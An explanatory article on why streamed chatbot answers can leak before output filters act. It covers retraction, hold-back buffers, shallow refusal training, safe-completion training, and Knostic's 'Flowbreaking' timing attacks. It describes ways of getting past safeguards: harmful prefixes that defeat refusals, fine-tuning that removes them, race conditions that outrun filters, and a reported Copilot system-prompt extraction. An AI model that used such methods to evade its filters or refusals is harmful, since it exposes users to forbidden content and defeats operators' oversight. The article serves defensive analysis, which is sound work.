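# Leaks from streamed chatbot answers and output filters: is the weakness in the model or in the application?

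## How a chatbot application sends and checks an answer

A chatbot consists of a language model, which writes text, and an application around it. The application takes in the user's question, gathers any extra material the model needs, shows the answer on the user's screen, and usually checks both question and answer against the operator's rules. Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a user can read text before the check rejects it.

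404 Media's *Microsoft's AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a harmless example. A Reddit user asked Microsoft Copilot, the chatbot built into Windows, what "gyatt" means. (It is slang, mostly an exclamation at the sight of a large backside.) Copilot wrote several lines of a dictionary-style answer, stopped mid-sentence, and replaced it all with a stock message, "Hmm…let's try a different topic."

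The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek does the same with political topics. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that when a user asks about the history of Tiananmen Square, the app starts to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deletes it and shows the message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." It also typed whole paragraphs about the Uyghur minority before replacing them with the same message. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan's legal status disappear seconds after DeepSeek had written it.

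### The path of one question

Following a single question, such as "What caused the Opium Wars?", through the application shows how an answer can appear and then vanish. The question comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), which examines the stage at which each of five Chinese chatbot services blocks content.

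The user's browser sends the question to the operator's server, where an input filter may first check the question on its own. If the filter rejects it, the server returns an error or a suggestion to change the subject, and the model never runs.

If the question passes, the application may search the web. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes this step for the version of Copilot Chat sold to organisations. The application shortens the question to a query of a few words, sends it to the Bing search engine without any user identifier, and uses the results to inform the answer. Microsoft calls this "grounding". The model then receives the question and the added material as one long input and starts to write.

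The answer then goes to the output filter, a component outside the model that checks the answer and can block it. Many developers call this filter a "guardrail", and some call it a "classifier". It can be as crude as a list of banned words, or it can be a second language model used only to sort text into allowed and forbidden. The chip maker NVIDIA sells software of the second kind, and the sample set-up in its *Stream Smarter and Safer* uses the same safety model to check both the user's question and the chatbot's answer.

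The application needs to check the answer as well as the question, because an innocent question can draw a forbidden answer. Ablove and colleagues give the example of "Who is the leader of China?", which reliably brings Xi Jinping's name into the answer and so sets off output filters that check for it. Models also make things up, so an operator cannot predict from the question everything the answer will contain.

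Finally the server sends the answer to the browser, and the browser displays it.

Microsoft lists the stages for Copilot Chat in much this order, but with an extra step before the answer goes back to the user. In that step, the application stores the question and answer in the organisation's own records for audits and legal searches. The final safety checks come later in the list. If the software follows this order, an answer that the checks reject is already on file, even though the user never receives it.

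### Tokens, chunks and the open connection

In principle, the model writes the answer, the filter checks it, and the server then sends it. Most operators do not want to wait for the whole answer to be written and checked before sending it.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far. A token is a short unit of text, often a word or part of one. A long answer can take many seconds to write. The operator can deliver the whole answer once it is complete, which is the default when other companies' programs call OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's developer guide. The operator can also stream the answer, which means sending it to the user in chunks while the model is still writing. A chunk can be anything from a few characters to several sentences.

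Streaming shows the user the start of an answer sooner, but it doesn't make the model faster. NVIDIA distinguishes two delays: the time to first token, measured from when the user submits the question, and the gap between one token and the next. Streaming shortens the user's wait for the first word and leaves the gap about the same. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the answer runs to 500. Without streaming, the user looks at an empty screen for ten seconds. With streaming, the first word appears almost immediately, and the user can read while the rest arrives over the same ten seconds. This makes a strong commercial case for streaming, because people give up on software that seems to have frozen.

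Ordinarily, a browser sends a request, the server sends one reply, and the exchange ends. Streaming needs a connection that stays open so that the server can keep sending messages. A common way to do this is a web standard set out in *Server-sent events* by WHATWG, the body that maintains the HTML standard. The server sends short plain-text messages and marks the end of each with a blank line. When the browser reaches the blank line, it passes that message to the program running in the web page without waiting for the rest. In a chatbot's page, the program adds the new text to what is already on the screen, so the answer appears to type itself.

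All five services that Ablove and colleagues studied work this way. For the Opium Wars question, the chatbot Kimi sent "The", then " Op", then "ium". Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sent slightly larger pieces, such as "The Opium" and then " Wars were ". The sample output in OpenAI's guide arrives in twelve chunks, most of them a single word.

A filter can't tell whether a chunk like " Op" is harmful, because it could be the start of opium, opera or optimism. OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes moderation harder because partial answers "may be more difficult to evaluate". If a developer asks OpenAI to score an answer for harmful content, the scores come only once the answer is complete, not with the chunks.

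### The release point

For anyone designing or assessing such a system, the most useful point to locate on this path is the release point, when text leaves the operator's server. Until then, the text is in the server's memory, and the operator can discard it without anyone outside knowing it existed. Once released, the text is on someone else's machine and the operator can no longer recall it.

Many companies build their chatbot on a model that another firm runs. The model provider's server streams chunks of text to the company's server, which passes them on to the user. The company can still hold back a chunk after it leaves the provider, so the release point is at the last server the company controls. Assessors can easily put it in the wrong place, and they will not find it if they read only the provider's documentation.

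Deleting text from the screen happens after the release point. In one example from WHATWG's standard for server-sent events, a server sends an "add" message, then a "remove" message, then another "add". The removal is another message sent over the same connection, after the first "add". The format has four fields (event type, data, identifier and reconnection time), and none of them can undo a message that the browser has already received. The program in the web page determines what "remove" does.

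Retraction is the removal of text from the user's screen after it has been sent. It changes only the display, and the user may already have read the text. Futurism described a Reddit user's screen recording of an answer that DeepSeek then removed, so the deleted text kept circulating. The text may also have reached the user's machine without staying on the screen. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete two-sentence answer, but the user was left with only a content warning.

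Exposure is the amount of forbidden text that passes the release point before the filter stops the answer. In the Qwen case, it was the entire answer. An operator can reduce exposure with a hold-back buffer, which is server memory that keeps text from the user until the filter has approved it. The operator can also accept some exposure for speed by using asynchronous checking, where the filter checks text already on its way to the user.

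Vendors are open about this tradeoff. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which documents the company's own filtering software, says that the default is to finish every check before showing anything. It warns that with the faster setting, forbidden content "may briefly appear" before the filter acts. The content may be on the screen only briefly, but it can't be recalled once it has been sent. NVIDIA is more exact about its own early-sending mode. When the filter flags text, the software puts an error message into the stream, but the text "might have already been sent to the user", and NVIDIA leaves the application that called its software to deal with that.

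### Refused, blocked or retracted

A user who gets an apology instead of an answer cannot easily tell which of three things happened. These possibilities differ greatly in what has left the server.

The model itself may refuse a request. Developers train a language model first to predict the next token, then to follow instructions, and then in a further stage that includes refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests with a reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." The application sends this reply in chunks like any other answer, but it contains nothing forbidden that could leak. Refusal training does not always work, because a model's output varies from one run to the next and because some inputs, called jailbreaks, get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Ablove and colleagues cite a long line of research in which jailbreaks worked, both on models that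 anyone can download and on commercial services.

The filter may instead have blocked the answer before release. In that case, the model may well have written the forbidden text, but the text never left the server. According to its page on safety checks, OpenAI does this to some GPT-5 users whom it suspects of breaking its rules. It holds back the stream while it runs additional checks, then starts streaming if the answer passes or sends no tokens if it fails. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait.

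The third possibility is that the application retracts text after releasing it, as with Copilot and DeepSeek. The filter does the same work as when it blocks an answer, and it may even be the same filter flagging the same words. The only difference is that it acts after the text has reached the user's machine.

Some systems stop an answer partway through without retracting the text already sent. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how this works for its Claude models. When a filter stops an answer during streaming, the developer's application receives the text written so far, followed by a signal that the answer ended in a refusal. The developer then decides whether to leave that text in front of the user. OpenAI says that, for organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep, an error for a suspicious cybersecurity request can similarly arrive mid-stream. If the developer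 has been passing the chunks straight on to the user, this kind of cut-off exposes text in the same way as retraction.

Anthropic also tells developers how to distinguish the three cases. A refusal by the model comes as standard text, a stop by the streaming filter comes with the refusal signal, and a question that fails the input checks returns an error. Because the server reports a filter stop as a successful response, a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it. To measure how often an output filter acts on a live service, developers need to track the refusal signal.

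Outsiders have a harder time telling when a filter has acted. DeepSeek's input filter shows the user an ordinary-looking apology with no warning, and Ablove and colleagues had to examine the data passing between server and browser to tell it from a refusal by the model. An answer can also vanish without a filter being involved. Connell (2026), in *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error*, complained that Copilot would get to the end of a reply and then remove it, in every conversation and on both his phone and his computer. A software fault is the more likely explanation, since a filter is unlikely to block everything he asked. An assessor who counts all vanished answers as filter decisions will therefore include some faults.

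Filters also produce false positives, meaning they block text that the operator's rules allow. The Copilot answer about "gyatt" was probably a false positive, unless Microsoft forbids its chatbot to define mildly rude slang. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* allows for such errors by telling users that a notice of an additional check does not by itself mean they broke a rule, and by giving them a way to report harmless requests that the system keeps blocking. Streaming makes false positives more visible because the user sees the acceptable text before the filter removes it.

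### Two kinds of forbidden content

What an operator wants to keep from the user falls broadly into two kinds, and they get into the answer by different routes.

The first is dangerous general knowledge, which OpenAI's additional checks on biology and cybersecurity are meant to catch. The model learned it in training and carries it into every conversation. The application did not supply it and cannot remove it. The developer cannot reliably remove it either because, as Ablove and colleagues argue, the training data is so large that excluding everything objectionable is practically impossible. The political facts that DeepSeek deletes also come from training. Chinese law forbids them, and few people elsewhere would call them dangerous, but they pose the same problem for an engineer because the model has learned something that the operator must not publish.

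The second kind is confidential data that the application gave to the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, gives the model emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open. Microsoft says Copilot cannot reach anything else. After the model has written its answer, the application runs checks for security, compliance and privacy, according to Microsoft's training material. NVIDIA gives the example of a bank whose chatbot works with live transaction data and must not disclose account details.

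For confidential data, the operator can also act before the model starts writing. The application can leave the data out of the model's input, since the model cannot reveal data it never had. NVIDIA's software includes a filter that removes sensitive passages from retrieved documents before the model receives them.

The two kinds also differ in how much text must be exposed to cause harm. Dangerous instructions usually run to many steps, so a user who gets only the first two sentences may gain very little. An account number or password is complete in a dozen or so characters and fits inside one chunk. A filter also cannot detect it by topic, as it can a discussion of pathogens, because whether a string of digits is confidential depends on whose it is and who is asking. The filter has that information only if the application supplies it.

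### Model or application

In a small experiment, Meyer ran a reduced version of DeepSeek's model on a laptop, with no DeepSeek server involved. DeepSeek publishes several of these reduced versions, which are smaller models from other developers that carry over some of what the large model learned. He reports that the one on the laptop answered questions about both Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. It declined to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, although it answered the same question about Donald Trump. This suggests that the deletions came from the application on DeepSeek's servers, while at least one refusal came from the model. The comparison is imperfect because the laptop ran a different and much smaller model, but it shows why people can blame different parts of the system for the same vanishing answer.

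One side of the dispute places the weakness in the model because it wrote text that it should have declined to write. On this view, everything the application does afterwards is an attempt to contain the damage. The other side places the weakness in the application because the operator chose to send text before the check was complete and, where the data was confidential, chose to give it to the model. Which side is right determines whether the developers who train models or the operators who deploy them should fix the weakness. The two sides disagree about when the application should release text, whether a filter can judge an unfinished answer, and how much would leak even if the application checked every word first.

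## The view that the weakness lies in the model

An output filter can leak only text the model has written. When the model refuses, chunk size, filter speed and the position of the release point make no difference. People who place the weakness in the model therefore treat a streaming leak as a symptom of a failed refusal and would fix the refusal.

The case for this view is strongest where no operator stands between the model and the user. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's filter. Meyer's laptop experiment was a small example. The filter was on DeepSeek's servers and so did not apply, but the refusal about Xi Jinping remained because it was in the weights.

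Developers who keep their weights private also want the model to behave safely without outside safeguards. A system card is the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its tests for forbidden content without the surrounding safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, goes further with a related safeguard, the monitors that stop a model from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI wants future models never to set those monitors off.

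### How developers train refusals

Refusal training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the first stage, people write good answers to a set of requests, including refusals of harmful ones, and training adjusts the model's weights until it imitates those answers. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, people or other models rate them, and further training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely.

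The resulting refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put 330 harmful requests to two small models with published weights. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and one of Google's Gemma models opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Most of the models' apparent safety comes from those opening words. The researchers took the base versions of the two models, which had no refusal training, and made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model's training text contains many apologies, and an apology is rarely followed by the thing apologised for. So training can make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

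Qi and colleagues then checked whether training had taken this shortcut. They measured how far the trained model's predictions differed from the base model's at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

A little probability shows why this matters. The chance that a model writes a given harmful answer is the chance of its first token, multiplied by the chance of everything else given that first token:

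P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero and the model passes its tests, even if the second factor stays at 1. In that extreme case, a model that somehow gets past the first token will write the whole answer.

Neither stage of training does much to correct this. In the first stage, the people who write sample answers don't write any that start explaining a crime and then stop and refuse. In the second stage, a model that already opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalises the text that would come after one.

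When the researchers had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from a harmful prefix of only five tokens, 42.1% of its answers were harmful. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%. This is a problem for operators who stream answers, because the model is least likely to stop itself once forbidden text has started to appear, which leaves only the filter to block the rest.

### Training a model to stop partway

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the weakness directly by training the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately after the request, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

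After this training, the model continued harmfully from a five-token prefix in 2.8% of cases and from a 40-token prefix in 4.5%. It lost little usefulness, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a standard helpfulness test falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. On the same 330 requests, the success rates of two other kinds of jailbreak also fell, one from 36.5% to 18.4% and the other from 54.9% to 11.3%. These are large gains for 256 training examples, but both jailbreaks still sometimes worked.

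*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes this approach further by training models in a staged order. Across three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as a standard form of preference training. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The paper credits this for the models' better resistance to attacks that get past the opening words.

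*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer grows longer, the model's internal state differs more clearly from its state during a harmless one. But the researchers could read this difference well only at special marker tokens they inserted into the answer, and the signal was much weaker in the tokens the model had written. The model therefore seems to contain the information needed to refuse late in an answer, but that information doesn't reliably affect what it writes next.

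A late refusal also leaves a risk of exposure that these papers don't measure, because they study models rather than chatbots. If the model writes 60 harmful tokens and then stops, a streaming application may already have sent all 60 to the user, even though the model recovered. That may be tolerable if the tokens are the start of a long laboratory procedure, but not if they contain a password.

### A safe answer in place of a refusal

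Ordinary refusal training has another fault. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training the model to make a yes-or-no decision about the user's request. The paper's example is a technical question about setting off fireworks by wire. OpenAI's o3 model answered one version in full, with component specifications, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for exactly the same information. A user with bad intentions can therefore get the answer by asking in a neutral tone.

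Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on the content of its answer instead, using a two-stage method they call safe-completion training.

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the written safety policy for that subject. It works through the policy and writes an answer in one of three forms: a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. A second model discards answers that break the policy. GPT-5 then trains on the reasoning and the answer, but with the policy text removed from the request, so that it has to learn the policy.
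2. The model writes its own answers, and each one gets two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for safety and *h* for helpfulness. The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*.

OpenAI multiplies a response's helpfulness and safety scores to get its reward. With invented scores, a detailed set of bomb instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of why such devices are dangerous and regulated might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore earns the highest reward by giving as much help as the policy allows and no more.

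The policy also changed. It used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier to cause, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not teach someone to steal a car.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and they compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison better isolates the effect of that training, because GPT-5 improved on o3 in many other ways.

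GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the cleaner comparison, safety improved on dual-use requests and stayed about level on the rest, with a small decline on malicious requests about crime. Most of the gain in that comparison was in helpfulness.

For a system that leaks, the most relevant result may be how harmful the remaining failures were. In a test of 620 requests related to biological weapons, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% of GPT-5's. If a filter acts too late on an unsafe answer from GPT-5, the user is therefore less likely to have received anything usable. This is the best argument for fixing the model even if one expects the filter to be slow.

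Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic grading. On 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, taken from ordinary traffic, they judged 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe. That still leaves one in ten of GPT-5's answers unsafe. The main experiments did not test the model against a persistent attacker.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) also tries to make refusals more constructive. It describes a wider move in research towards answers that are both safe and informative, and the approach is no longer limited to one company.

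### What the system cards of 2026 report

In ordinary use, current models rarely write forbidden text. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the last reply. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 would break its policy on sexual content. These figures describe the model's own output, so a filter would still have to catch about 700 replies with forbidden sexual content in every million.

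Results under attack are harder to compare, because some figures describe the model alone and others a system with safeguards around it. OpenAI's main published figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor are these:

| Test | What the figure describes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in cybersecurity jailbreak tests (higher is better) | The model, as OpenAI presents it | 59% | 91.5% |
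| Attacks through instructions hidden in outside material, over 15 attempts (lower is better) | Astra with safeguards enabled | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Data disclosure in simulated office work (lower is better) | The model without a policy on asking the user's approval; filters not stated | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| The same office tests (lower is better) | The model with that policy in its input; filters not stated | 8.8% | 4.5% |

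Only the first row supports the model side. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain and lists it as an improvement in the model, separate from its classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that its jailbreak tests target the model directly, without the safeguards used in the live service.

One set of tests in the card may overstate the gain, because other models had written the attacks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. OpenAI partly allowed for this by drawing half the attacks from an attacking model whose output it had not used in training. Astra also improved on its predecessors in OpenAI's tests where the attacker adapts over several turns of conversation and Astra succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

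A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, notes that this worst-case result is still far from 100%. Its author expects a determined attacker to get past the model's refusals and considers the outside monitoring the real defence.

### Training under attack

That seems right. A refusal rate of 91.5% gives less protection than it appears to, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real attempts aren't independent and a model may refuse some requests however often they are repeated. Still, an operator who relies on the model alone needs it to refuse every attempt.

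Developers do not rely on the model's refusals alone to prevent leaks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the first version of the company's filters in place. OpenAI also says its filters make jailbreaks much harder.

The argument from published weights has a similar flaw. The filter isn't published with the weights, but refusal training can be lost as well. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a comparable test, a training method of theirs that protects the opening tokens held the rate to 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning, meaning further training of its model on a customer's data, could impose this protection, but someone with the weights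 on their own computer can leave it out.

A simpler objection is that a person who runs a model at home has no operator's server to leak from and no release point. Published weights are a good reason to train models well, but they do little to explain why a company's chatbot sent text to a customer before its own filter rejected it.

### Who is asking

Better training can protect confidential data only up to a point, even when there is no attacker. Suppose an office assistant can read the personnel files, and both the head of personnel and a temporary worker ask it how much the company has set aside for redundancies. Only the head of personnel should get the figure. If the application gives the model the same documents and the same question in both cases, the model will produce the same range of answers for both people, however it has been trained.

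The application can add the user's role to the input, and training can teach the model to act on it. OpenAI has done something like this with Astra, which it trained to refuse more broadly for users flagged as potentially high risk, though the flag has to come from outside the model. Anthropic makes a similar division between whole products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

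Even with the right information in its input, a model makes mistakes. In OpenAI's simulated office work, which deliberately included ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra disclosed data in 4.5% of tests with the approval policy in place, about half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a poor rate for an access control, since a file server that opened the wrong folder once in every 22 difficult requests would be unacceptable. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, reports that malicious users can also extract private documents from chatbots that retrieve them to answer questions.

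Safe-completion training doesn't transfer well to this kind of secret either. A general answer about dangerous knowledge is safer than a detailed one because the harm comes from the details. But the temporary worker who gets only a tactful summary of the redundancy plan still learns that the plan exists.

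## The view that the weakness lies in the application around the model

People who place the weakness in the application argue that every model sometimes writes forbidden text, but that users see it only if the application sends it. If the operator finishes checking an answer before sending any of it, the filter's result always comes in time. The operator can make this change without retraining the model, and it works however often the model refuses.

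In November 2024 the security company Knostic named this kind of failure "Flowbreaking". *LLM Flowbreaking*, by its co-founder and chief executive, Gadi Evron, proposed it as a third class of attack on chatbots, alongside jailbreaking and prompt injection.

### Knostic's claim

A jailbreak targets the model's refusal training. Prompt injection targets applications that combine the developer's instructions and untrusted text in one input. The model may then obey instructions that an attacker has put in the untrusted text. In both cases the attacker tries to change what the model writes.

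Flowbreaking targets the parts of the system outside the model. Evron defines it as a class of attacks against "the implementation and architecture of LLM applications and agentic systems". An LLM is a large language model, and an agentic system takes actions for its user. The attacker either gets a component, such as the output filter, out of sync with the others or manipulates how the components interact. Even a filter that classifies every text correctly could fail this way if its decision arrives at the wrong time.

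Evron names four openings for such an attack:

1. The forbidden text is short or comes early in the answer, so the server can send all of it before the filter has enough to judge.
2. The filter reaches the right verdict, but only after the text has left.
3. An attacker overloads a component or exploits a bug in it, which disturbs the components that depend on it.
4. The application runs its checks in the wrong order or skips one.

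A streamed answer can leak because the filter is too slow or because it can't recognise forbidden text until the sentence is complete, and these faults need different repairs. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the filter takes half a second to check them. About 25 tokens leave the server in the meantime, more than enough for a password. A filter twice as fast would halve that number, but extra speed would not fix the second fault.

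Knostic demonstrated two attacks. In one, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT streamed text that broke their operators' rules and then retracted it. In the other, ChatGPT left such text on the screen because the filtering never finished. Knostic's press release, *New LLM attack class, Flowbreaking, successfully caused a widely used LLM* (2024), compares the attacks to race conditions, faults in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

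A third result appeared only in the trade press. SiliconANGLE's *Knostic research unveils timing-based vulnerabilities in AI large language models* reported that Knostic had also extracted Copilot's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. This would be a leak of confidential text that the application had supplied. Evron's post doesn't describe this result, so it is hard to assess.

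### How far the evidence goes

Evron's team found the deleted answer in the data that the server had sent, so the application had certainly released the text. Evron's explanation of why is less certain, because operators publish little about how they build their filters. His "best guess" is that a monitor checks the answer as it streams and triggers a retraction when it detects a problem. A filter that runs only on finished answers could look much the same from outside but would need a different fix.

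The examples are also hard to repeat. Evron warns that the prompts stopped working within hours to weeks and that his team had to keep writing new ones, although he describes one as consistently reproducible. He doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. He also names two different OpenAI models for what seems to be the same ChatGPT test.

The prompts may have soon stopped working because operators blocked particular questions while still sending text before checking it. If an operator had started checking text first, the whole method would have stopped working, and new prompts would not have revived it. But the models may also have changed, or answered differently from one run to the next.

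The most serious allegation has the least evidence. Knostic said that a chatbot gave "potential" self-harm instructions to a researcher posing as a girl. It withheld the details until it had informed the provider. Evron's summary describes ChatGPT giving such instructions to a girl, without mentioning that they were "potential" or that the girl was a researcher. Without the text of the answer, outsiders cannot tell how harmful it was or how much of it the user received.

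Knostic also had a commercial interest, since it sells access controls for language models, as Evron discloses. It had raised $3.3 million from investors by the time of SiliconANGLE's report. Evron ends by recommending that companies generate the whole answer before showing it and limit each user to the information they need to know. Knostic profits only from the second recommendation, which is still sensible for confidential data but does not address dangerous general knowledge.

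Ablove and colleagues' test of Qwen and the vendors' own documentation both confirm that text can go out before the filter acts, so this observation no longer depends on Knostic.

### Whether the model failed first

In *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) finds the attacks Knostic described interesting because they exploit the code around the model rather than the model itself. He notes that a modern chatbot has a lot of code between the user's typing and the model, and more between the model and the user's screen. He considers all of it exploitable and expected researchers to find many more such flaws within a year. He was commenting on Knostic's findings and ran no tests of his own.

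This reading needs a qualification, because Evron says his team used jailbreaking and prompt injection as a "gateway" to the other components. Where they did, the model failed by writing what it should have refused, and the application then failed by sending it. Those who place the weakness in the model can fairly point out that the application's failure would have been harmless without the model's.

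Both failures matter, but an operator can remove only one of them completely. The number of leaks caused by late filtering is

late leaks = forbidden answers written × share that the filter catches only after release

Training reduces the first factor, but no published method has been shown to eliminate it. Holding text until the check is complete guarantees that the second factor is zero.

OpenAI estimates that about 700 in a million replies from GPT-5.6 Sol contain forbidden sexual content. If a filter catches 90% of these, but always too late, and any exposure counts as a leak, then 630 replies leak because the filter is late and 70 because it misses them. Training that halved the model's failures would leave 350 leaks, while holding the text back until the filter has checked it would leave 70. Training would prevent more leaks if the filter caught fewer than half of the forbidden replies,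 so the argument for fixing the application depends on a reasonably good filter.

In other cases, the model was not at fault. At least one of Knostic's Copilot examples involved no trickery, and neither did the dictionary answer that 404 Media described or the case of the office assistant that tells a temporary worker the redundancy budget. Schneier's reading fully fits these cases.

### Safety as a property of a system in use

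Eight months before Knostic, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also stop legitimate marketing. They find the same pattern in disinformation. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones, so a propagandist could be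 effective with a model that never wrote anything untrue.

The argument also applies to confidential data such as the redundancy figure, because whether the data may be disclosed depends on who is asking, and the text does not show that either.

"AI safety is not a model property" gives less support to output filters than its title suggests. A filter that reads only the answer lacks the same context that the model lacks, so it can't tell a phishing email from an ordinary one either. Most of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are further from the model, such as the email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses that protect the recipient. They also think it is easier to find malicious users afterwards, by reviewing an account with hundreds of queries, than to judge each query as it arrives. Such a review can get an account closed, but it comes too late to stop the user from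 reading a leaked password.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented.

Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* illustrates this view with an application that can produce only two outputs, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. A chatbot operator can't restrict answers to two phrases without destroying the product, but can exercise a weaker form of the same control by deciding what has to happen before any text leaves the server.

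In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. This view fits streaming leaks better than either blanket statement. The model should refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, but the application's developers decide whether to send text before checking it, and training the model doesn't change that decision.

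### A new class or an old mistake

Three days after Knostic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *LLM Flowbreaking*, doubted that this was a new class of vulnerability. Evron credits him and one other person with introducing the concept of prompt injection. Willison argued that anyone who displays text to users should expect some of them to keep it, and he thought retraction was closer to "safety theatre" than to serious protection. He had watched an earlier Claude model delete an almost complete podcast transcript that it was tidying up for him, because the hosts had started talking about bomb threats.

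His objection is convincing for retraction. It does not cover overloaded or exploited components, but for those Evron relies mainly on other people's academic work, which he says led to a memory error and the disclosure of another user's prompt.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a security catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, numbers and describes each known kind of flaw in software and hardware. If Flowbreaking were a new kind of flaw, a streaming leak should be hard to place in the catalogue.

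Knostic's comparison with a race condition is only a rough fit. By MITRE's strict definition, a race condition arises when one process can change something that another process needs exclusive use of. In a typical streaming leak, nothing changes the text that the filter is checking, but the server doesn't wait for the result. Retracting an answer is much closer to one of MITRE's real examples, because both leave a short gap by undoing something only after it has happened. According to CVE Find's *CWE-362*, which reproduces those examples, a computer chipset detected forbidden attempts to unlock its start-up software and then reversed them, which gave attackers a short time to make changes.

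MITRE's *CWE-367* covers race conditions in which a program checks something and then uses it, but the thing changes in between. For example, a program may confirm that a user is allowed to edit a file, and an attacker may swap the file before the program opens it. Asynchronous checking reverses this order, because the server sends the text before the check is complete. The entry does fit one design mistake, in which the filter approves a prefix and the application then sends it together with newer tokens that the approval doesn't cover.

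MITRE's advice on these races is relevant even where its description of them doesn't fit. It says that shortening the time between check and use "will not fix the problem", although it can make an attack harder. The same is true of speeding up a filter that runs alongside the stream. MITRE's most basic advice, which is close to Willison's complaint about theatre, is to omit a check that can't guarantee anything, because it creates a false sense of security.

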